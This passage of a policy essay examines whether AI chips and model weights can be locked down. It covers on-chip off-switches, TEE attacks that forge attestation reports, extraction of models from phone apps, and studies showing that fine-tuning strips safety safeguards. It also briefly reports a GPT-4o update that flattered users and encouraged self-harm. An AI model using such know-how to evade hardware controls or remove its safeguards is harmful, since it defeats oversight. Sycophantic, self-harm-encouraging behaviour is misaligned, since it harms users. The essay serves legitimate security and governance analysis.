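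| Labour | $10 | $60 |
| Risk of ruining the device | $6 (1% of $600) | $20 (5% of $400) |
| Lost online services | $0 | $70 |
| Total (*c*) | $16 | $200 |

An owner who would pay $50 to run homebrew would install the download but not buy the chip. An owner who would otherwise buy ten games at $60 each saves $600, so even the chip is worth buying. Microsoft therefore set its target for the Xbox One at the price of ten games.

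The company earns $30 on each chip and must sell 33,334 of them to recover its $1 million. If it expects the threat of prosecution to cut sales to 20,000, which would recover only $600,000, it will not make the chip.

A maker can raise *c* without making the flaw harder to find. If updates force an owner to repeat the free jailbreak six times a year, the yearly cost rises from $16 to $96. Bans and refusals by banks also raise *c*. These measures depend on each owner having to alter a device. That would no longer be true of an AI model once somebody had copied and published its weights.

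Raising *F* works best against people who need to make a profit. Hobbyists such as fail0verflow spent months on the PlayStation 3 without selling anything, partly because Sony had annoyed them. Others may be able to recover far more than $1 million from a single use of a flaw, even if no other owner wants it.

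## Field and laboratory tests of locks on AI processors

People who want locks on AI chips propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip to check or limit how its owner uses it. As examples of locks already in use, CNAS cites the iPhone, Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres, and the security chips in players' computers that many multiplayer games use to prevent cheating. According to CNAS, the chips that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sell already have many of the features its policies would need.

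That makes a good case that chip makers can build such features, but a weaker one that the features would withstand a determined owner. Google owns the chips it checks, so its lock doesn't have to resist a hostile owner. The iPhone's lock does, and hackers can now open the boot ROM of every model from the 4S to the 11. CNAS accepts that the technology needs hardening first, and considers three settings in which chip owners are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

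### Licences that run out

CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was valid. Under Apple's system, Ben could keep version 8 on his phone for as long as he liked, but the owner of one of these chips would have to accept updates to keep it working. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security.

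*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar scheme called offline licensing. The report came out of a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, and lists protection against physical tampering among the open challenges.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a design that concentrates the lock in one place. An extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. If somebody broke into the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Ansari points out that the extra processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much monitoring all that traffic would slow the chip. FlexHEG's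 designers say that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

Another option is to use processors already on the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls such processors especially promising because they have direct access to the chip's state and are harder to tamper with than a separate part.

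### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock across the whole chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, which would run only while the block had an allowance left.

Suppose a licence allows 1,000 operations, though a real one would allow far more. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number and sends back the signature. The block checks it with a public key built into its circuits and adds 1,000 to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block stops working. An old licence can't be reused because each one must match a new random number, and the chip holds no secret worth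 extracting because its key is public.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. The share of the chip that 10,000 blocks would take up is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Petrie argues that this many blocks would reverse attackers' usual advantage of needing only one weak place. Bliss showed that two well-timed glitches can reach even a hardened boot ROM. On Petrie's chip, an attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip without damaging nearby circuits.

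Suppose somebody disables the blocks one at a time with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for editing circuits, and each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact. The chance that the chip survives 10,000 edits is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. Petrie says in one place that an attacker must get round every block and in another that a majority would do. With 5,000 edits, the chance rises to about one in 150.

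Glitching is different because a failed attempt usually leaves the chip working. If an attacker could work on one block at a time and keep each success, the attempts needed for each block would add up instead of multiplying. At 100 tries a block, 10,000 blocks would take a million tries, or about two days at the speed of Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One. To counter this, Petrie's defences would have the blocks make their checks at random times and reset a block's allowance when detectors picked up a glitch.

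The blocks also have to fail independently. A mistake in a shared design would be in all 10,000, and a thief with the authoriser's private key could license any chip that trusted it, much as Sony's leaked key worked on every PlayStation 3. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. Several parties would have to jointly approve each licence, and different batches of chips would trust different keys.

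No working prototype of such an on-chip lock exists, according to an assessment that Ansari cites. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough, because protection against glitching and power measurement takes up space in smartcards and payment terminals. But blocks four times as large would still occupy only 2% of the chip, so space is probably a smaller obstacle than the design work of fitting the blocks among circuits tuned for speed. Ansari's timeline adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Together with CNAS's estimate, that makes five and a half to eight years.

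Owners of isolated data centres may also object to sending random numbers out. Petrie estimates the total at about 10 kilobytes per chip. That is enough for several hundred blocks if each uses a 16-byte number, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

Even a perfect off-switch would not freeze a model, because it would control only whether a chip ran. The owner of a licensed chip could still load altered weights. Petrie suggests later versions could license a chip for particular weights only. But a copy of the weights would still run on any chip without the blocks, including every AI chip sold so far.

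### A limit that buyers wanted to remove

Nvidia has already sold chips with a built-in limit on what owners could do with them. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for games. The GeForce RTX 3060, released on 25 February, detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

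The limit on mining speed lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March Nvidia published a test driver, version 470.05, that let some cards mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

From May 2021, Nvidia sold other models with a revised mining limit. That August, a mining program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of the full mining speed. In May 2022, about 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, so the limit no longer mattered.

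The faulty driver was genuine Nvidia software, so a signature check would not reject it. Anti-rollback could have blocked it later, but only if Nvidia had been able to make every card and computer refuse the older version. A chip that enforces rules on AI would also depend on its maker never releasing the wrong file.

The limit also had to recognise a kind of calculation, which is harder than checking a file. Miners ran their own programs, whose authors could keep changing them until the card no longer slowed them down. Some proposals for AI chips would have the same difficulty. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured this in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

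The limit probably still helped Nvidia, since it made the cards less attractive to miners for more than a year. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies might want similar controls to stop customers from connecting large numbers of gaming chips for AI training, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service.

### Attacks on protected server memory

Attacks on trusted execution environments are the most relevant tests of whether a model's weights can be kept private. An AI server contains GPUs and an ordinary processor from Intel or AMD, which uses memory modules plugged into slots on the circuit board. The developer's program runs in a protected area of that processor, and the processor encrypts everything it writes to the modules. Intel's current version of this protection is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel version, SGX, protects single programs.

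Nvidia's protection for GPUs builds on these. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks the server using one signed report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the whole chain of evidence passes. Ansari, relying on earlier work, named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as this technology's main limitation. Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, also encrypts the links between GPUs, so the protection can now cover a larger model.

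In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server could cheaply defeat the processor's part of this arrangement. A small device placed between the processor and a memory module let them observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

| Attack | Year | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) | The key that signs attestation reports |
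| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected program on AMD |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the price of WireTap. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. SecurityWeek also reports that another attack, BadRAM, had already broken AMD's protection in late 2024 with $10 of equipment.

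The TEE.fail attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most because it works on DDR5, the newer kind of memory, and therefore on the processors used to verify Nvidia's GPUs. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and describe the attack as within reach of hobbyists.

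The weakness is that when a server processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer who cannot decrypt anything still sees two patterns, and needs to identify only one of them to know every answer. Intel's earlier protection for PCs avoided this by mixing in a value that changed at every write, and the Secure Enclave in an iPhone keeps such a value for each block of memory. Intel dropped the changing value on servers to increase the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

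### What a forged report allows

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports that a program was running under Intel's protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection, by presenting another computer's GPU report as their own.

A developer's server that relied on a false attestation report would send the decryption key for a frozen model's weights to an unprotected machine. Stolen attestation keys cause the same failure on phones.

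The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network worth about $57 million at the time. Secret's computers all hold the same master key inside SGX, which is supposed to hide it from the computers' operators. The researchers took a key from the protected area of one computer and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without forging a report. If a developer shipped the same AI model to many customers, the model's weights would be a similar shared secret.

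The makers did not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. For the two earlier attacks, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It suggested a memory-integrity setting on newer processors for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the encryption on current processors with an update. The flaw will therefore last as long as the chips, as a flaw in a boot ROM does.

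The makers' answer matches what they promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that the design assumes the cloud company might misuse its control of the server's software but won't attack the hardware. That works reasonably well for a bank that rents a server in a guarded building. A developer who ships a model to a customer's own machine can't rely on the same assumption, because the customer has the hardware. Even *PAL\*M* (2026), a design that lets a machine prove properties of a large AI model, puts physical attacks out of scope.

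### Follow-ups in 2026

Research since then has not solved the problem. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) confirms that a fix requires new memory-encryption circuits inside the processor. In the meantime, it proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they hold. Several services that relied on attestation alone have started to check that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. These measures restore protection by relying on the people who guard the building, so they cannot help a developer whose opponent owns it.

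*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) used software alone to bypass AMD's protection and extract a secret from its EPYC Milan server processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. The attack exploited a flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts firmware, and another in the controller for the chip's fuses. The makers' reply about physical access does not cover this attack.

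The weights are also exposed on the GPU itself. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode controls which code may read the GPU's memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. That memory is in the same package as the GPU, so it is much harder to tap than a module in a slot. An attacker who could forge an attestation report would not need to tap it, because the developer would already have sent them the key.

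Some hardware specialists doubt that a dedicated security chip would solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites one such specialist, unnamed, who said the security community had broken every hardware security module it could get hold of. That claim rests on one person's recollection, and others interviewed for the study thought such modules would help. Nvidia's GPUs use a processor with broader duties instead of a dedicated security chip.

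### Whom a chip has to stop

Ansari argues that asking whether a chip is tamper-proof is the wrong test, because the answer depends on the attacker, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who | Likely attacks | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Changing weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting errors in licence checks | Signed firmware and secure boot, properly enforced |
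| 2 | Well-funded groups that are not states | Measuring power use, glitching | Making an attack cost more than compliance |
| 3 | States with specialised laboratories | Editing and probing circuits, planting a flaw at the factory | Making sure an attack leaves evidence |

TEE.fail suggests that the first two tiers are closer together than the table implies. A company that wanted to run a model outside its licence could afford $1,000 of second-hand equipment as easily as a well-funded group, though it would need someone with the skill to use it.

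Ansari expects even states to struggle to edit chips in large numbers, since altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. A state would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacture, where one change affects every chip. Petrie similarly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and assumes an opponent with a secret budget of about $1 billion.

That reasoning works for rules about computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips. It does not work for keeping weights secret, because one successful attack is enough to expose them.

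### Seals and inspectors

Because no chip is likely to withstand an attack by a state, Ansari proposes making chips tamper-evident, so that inspectors can tell afterwards if someone has interfered with them. The proposal follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material. A country that signed an agreement on AI could still attack its own chips, but it would risk being caught. CNAS also recommends tamper evidence as a relatively feasible next step where inspectors can visit occasionally, with tamper-proof chips as a later goal.

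Suppose a country has 10,000 chips and secretly alters 100 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the country alters a single chip to extract a model's weights, the same inspection has a 3% chance of finding that chip. Tamper evidence can deter a government that fears exposure, but it cannot make the weights secret again once they have been extracted.

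The inspectors would also have to check more than the chip. The 2025 attacks targeted the processor's connection to memory without opening the processor, so a seal on the processor alone would not reveal them. Ansari rates inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring of a site.

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if the signing key is still inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer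 from a computer near the server while the chip was in another country.

American legislators have taken up location checks before more ambitious proposals. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives. The bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of its becoming law, and would have the Commerce Department study further security mechanisms. Since CNAS's lowest estimate for hardened hardware is 18 months, only features that chips already have could meet the 180-day deadline.

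## Experiments on AI models that users already hold

A lock on a console or an AI chip controls what one machine runs, so even after somebody publishes a tool for breaking it, each owner still has to alter their own machine. A copied weight file has to be altered only once, because whoever alters it can send the changed copy to anyone, and the recipients don't have to break a lock.

### One break for every user

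In the cost model for devices, each altered device cost *F*/*N* + *c*: a share of the one-time cost *F* among *N* owners, plus each owner's own cost *c*. With weights, one person pays the cost of altering the file, *a*, on everybody's behalf. The other users pay only *d*, the cost of getting a copy. The average cost per copy is

(*F* + *a*) / *N* + *d*

The maker of the soldered console chip spent $1 million developing it. Each altered console cost another $170, counting the chip at its $20 manufacturing cost instead of its $50 price. In a hypothetical AI case, extracting a model's weights also costs $1 million, altering them costs $50, and downloading a copy costs $1.

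| Number of users | Cost per altered console | Cost per copy of the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,170 | $1,000,051 |
| 20,000 | $220 | $51 |
| 1,000,000 | $171 | $2 |

The cost per console never falls below $170, and the maker can raise that minimum with bans and compulsory updates. A developer whose weights have leaked has no such minimum to raise. If altering the weights cost $1,000 instead of $50, the increase split among 20,000 users would be about five cents each. Users need a computer that can run the model, but the unaltered model requires the same computer.

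Whoever extracts the weights may not share them, as spyware makers keep their flaws secret. *N* then stays small, and the weights have to be worth $1 million to a single holder. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, *F* is zero.

### Models inside phone apps

App developers have shipped small AI models to phones for years, so phones have the longest record of attempts to hide a model from its user.

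Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of them (41%), the model had no protection, so anyone who unpacked the app could get it. The others encrypted their models, but an app has to decrypt a model before using it. The researchers ran some of these apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They report a recovery rate of 66% from a small sample, though they recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps in which they got the model to run, which is 62%.

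Those 18 models were in 347 apps because companies that sell functions such as face recognition license the same model to many developers. Each extraction exposed an average of about 19 apps.

Later studies used larger samples. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. It describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and a tool called DeMistify that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. It also reports that attacks which read a model from memory, or infer it from signals such as power use, often fail on real apps, so Sun and colleagues' 66% may be too high for encrypted models in general. Researchers have worked on the problem, since half of the defences in the review aim to prevent this kind of theft, but many app developers apparently neglect it.

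Large language models cost far more to train than a face detector, so their developers would lose more if the weights leaked. According to *TZ-LLM* (2025), the owner of a jailbroken phone could obtain a language model's weights. The paper proposes running the model inside the phone's trusted execution environment.

### Models inside phone operating systems

Phone makers control the chain of trust beneath their own models, so those models ought to be better protected than models in apps. SafetyCore is a Google service that checks images for sensitive content on Android phones. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), researchers recovered the service's model from stored files without running the model. They concluded that encryption would not have been enough, because anyone with administrator rights can capture a model as the phone loads it.

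Apple builds hundreds of small models into its systems for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when to finish charging the battery. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from six Apple system releases, an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone. They could read the weights in 368 of the files, or 32%, without decrypting anything. Some of that evidence is weak, since 43 of 281 separate blocks of weights passed the test for readable weights only because every number sampled was the same. The researchers also converted 155 of 855 compiled models into a form that ordinary software can load and run.

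They then altered a model on the virtual iPhone they had jailbroken. Changing 16 bytes in a model that predicts the user's interactions reversed its answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. They saw no check that detected the change. On an ordinary iPhone, the seal over the system's files should prevent such an edit, but the jailbreak had suspended the seal, which was the model's only protection against alteration.

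Apple also intends some of its models to change. Eleven have a setting that lets the device retrain them so they can adapt to its user. A seal that Apple signs in advance cannot cover a model that is supposed to change on each phone. Apple delivers other models as separate downloads, stored outside the sealed system files.

Apple declined three other reports from the team because none of the problems crossed a security boundary. The team did not send Apple the result about altered weights.

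### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer who expects people to get a model's weights can try to make the model hard to change usefully. Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to make it forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning). Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on new examples, can undo both. Researchers therefore measure a protection by how much fine-tuning it survives, counted in steps (small adjustments of the weights) or tokens (the fragments of words that a model trains on).

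Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed the first strong protection for language models. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, fine-tunes a copy for a few steps as an attacker would, and measures how far the safeguard has slipped. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this with other attacks. In effect, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

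λ₁ · (average harm after an attack on *θ*) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. Without the second term, the developer could win by filling the model with noise.

With one measure of harm, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack, but with another it resisted the whole simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps.

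That verdict did not hold up when a team led by Qi repeated the tests on TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random starting point, the training software, the schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across the field. Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best protections survive several hundred steps when other teams test them.

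Two larger tests followed in 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had added defences, including TAR. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

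Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They surveyed 15 defences, built six of them separately into each of four models, and kept fine-tuning each defended model for three passes through the same data at each of three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of scale. In the fastest runs on Llama-3.1, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

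Some defences held up better than others. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, although harmfulness still rose slightly by the end. In some other runs, the model became harmful only while also losing general ability. This is a partial success for the defender, since a harmful but incompetent model is less useful to an attacker.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacker moving second. The developer must choose a defence before release, and designs it against an attack of some assumed length. The attacker then has the weights and can train for longer. Console owners had the same advantage over Microsoft, because nothing limited how often they could restart an Xbox.

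### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Xbox One's developer mode relied on a similar idea, since it never loaded the keys to commercial games. Filtering limits what somebody can gain by changing the weights, though it does not freeze them.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter searched each training document for words associated with biological threats and, in one version, passed suspicious documents to a small AI classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

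The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models still resisted relearning it, and their resistance was more than ten times greater than earlier methods had achieved. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid a defence added after training.

The attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. If renting each chip costs $3 an hour, the total is roughly $100, so an attacker could easily afford to train for much longer than the researchers did. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about resistance to thousands of training steps, which may take only minutes to run and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure how much the need for suitable training data would hinder an attacker.

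Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example in a scientific paper, and more filtering would not either. Adding a second defence reduced this use, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to about one billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that pushed the model away from correctly predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

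| Protection | Weights in the model | Further training it survived | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, when the test ended | 0.055% |
| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |

Suppression made the attack 20 times longer. Its advantage over filtering alone was threefold at 113 million weights and grew with model size. But the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of what the model was first trained on.

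The two results for filtering differ by a factor of 3,000. The models differ in size and subject, but the difference between the tests probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked specific questions about biology. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of a subject long before it learns the facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this, because their suppressed model was still behind on medical questions after it had caught up on medical text.

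Three other recent studies tested how well protection built in during training lasts:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found filtering up to ten times more robust than unlearning in a model of 1.8 billion weights. Larger models, however, needed proportionally less further training to recover.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined unwanted knowledge to parts of the model that the developer could then remove, and recovery was again slow.
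- In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and non-viral data closed part of the gap that filtering had opened, but further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole fields of science, and much less well for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It would be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

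### Altered models in public

Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, counting both original and altered ones. Gomes also reports that users increasingly publish their own versions instead of only using models that others have trained. Many of these versions are fine-tuned models or adapters, small files of extra numbers that change how a model behaves. Others have rounded weights so that they fit on an ordinary computer.

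People can modify these models repeatedly, each starting from someone else's version. A company might publish a model, which a hospital fine-tunes on medical questions in Portuguese. A hobbyist then merges the hospital's version with a model that writes code, and somebody else rounds the merged weights so that the model fits on a laptop. All three later versions may inherit a flaw in the company's model, but the company can repair only its own copy. Each step can also weaken the safeguards by accident, since even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does so. If the laptop version causes harm, it is hard to say which of the four parties is responsible.

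A freeze would prevent the hospital's useful changes along with malicious ones. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, these text models would equal 0.1% to 0.5% of the two million models on Hugging Face. Security companies found a similar share of phones rooted or jailbroken. But a published model can have many more users than a rooted phone, because other people can download it.

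Researchers can sometimes trace this descent. They have reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, though marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove are difficult to make. These methods help show how far a flawed model has spread, but they can't be used to recall it.

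### One version on the developer's servers

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids most of these difficulties, because it chooses which version everybody gets. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because other people hold the copies.

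The developer controls the model on the server, and users may want something different. Someone who depends on a particular version can't keep it if the developer withdraws it.

The server also protects the weights only if the developer doesn't let customers alter them. Many companies sell fine-tuning, and Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. He concludes that restricting open weights leaves the main weakness in place. That seems too strong, because a company that sells fine-tuning can examine the customer's data, monitor the altered model and switch it off, although its checks may miss a disguised attack.

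This control leaves users with less privacy and independence. Their data has to leave their device, which laws on health and financial data may forbid, and the service stops when they lose their connection. They also depend on whoever owns the computers. According to a 2024 count that Gomes cites, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and GPUs were available in 30 of them. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with GPUs.

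Weights kept on a server are still worth stealing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists preventing model theft as an unsolved problem, alongside building models that resist modification. A competitor may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on the original model's answers.

Casper and colleagues examine arrangements between these extremes, in which the user holds only part of a model or a protected copy of it:

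- The developer can keep some layers of the model on its server and give users the rest. Small hidden portions are easy to reconstruct, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down.
- The developer can publish an encrypted model that works on encrypted inputs without ever being decrypted. Existing methods manage tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times too few for a model with eight billion.
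- The developer can tie the model to approved hardware, which requires specialised, secure machines and may exclude developers with less money.

### The case for open weights

Gomes mainly argues that restricting weights may move the danger somewhere harder to see. He expects some users to turn to unapproved tools, some to depend more on foreign clouds, and some to move to providers outside Western regulation. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would lose the most, because downloading a model and adapting it to local needs is one of their few ways to control the AI they use.

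His evidence that people evade rules comes from restrictions on chips and workplace AI tools, not on model weights. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither example shows whether the people who evaded the rules did more harm than they would have done without any rules.

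Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, cite DeepSeek R1 as an example because it let outside researchers study a model close to the best available. Hossain and colleagues could not have tested 21 models as thoroughly through a company's server.

Gomes would keep weights open and put the checks in the chips, using designs such as FlexHEG. This would let a hospital adapt a model while making large-scale misuse easier to detect. But the approach relies on hardware that nobody has yet built and tested against owners determined to defeat it, and he acknowledges that older chips without the checks would remain in use.

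How much a restriction achieves also depends on what other developers do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers delays the spread of similar abilities by up to a year, or longer if the developers of open-weight models also hold theirs back.
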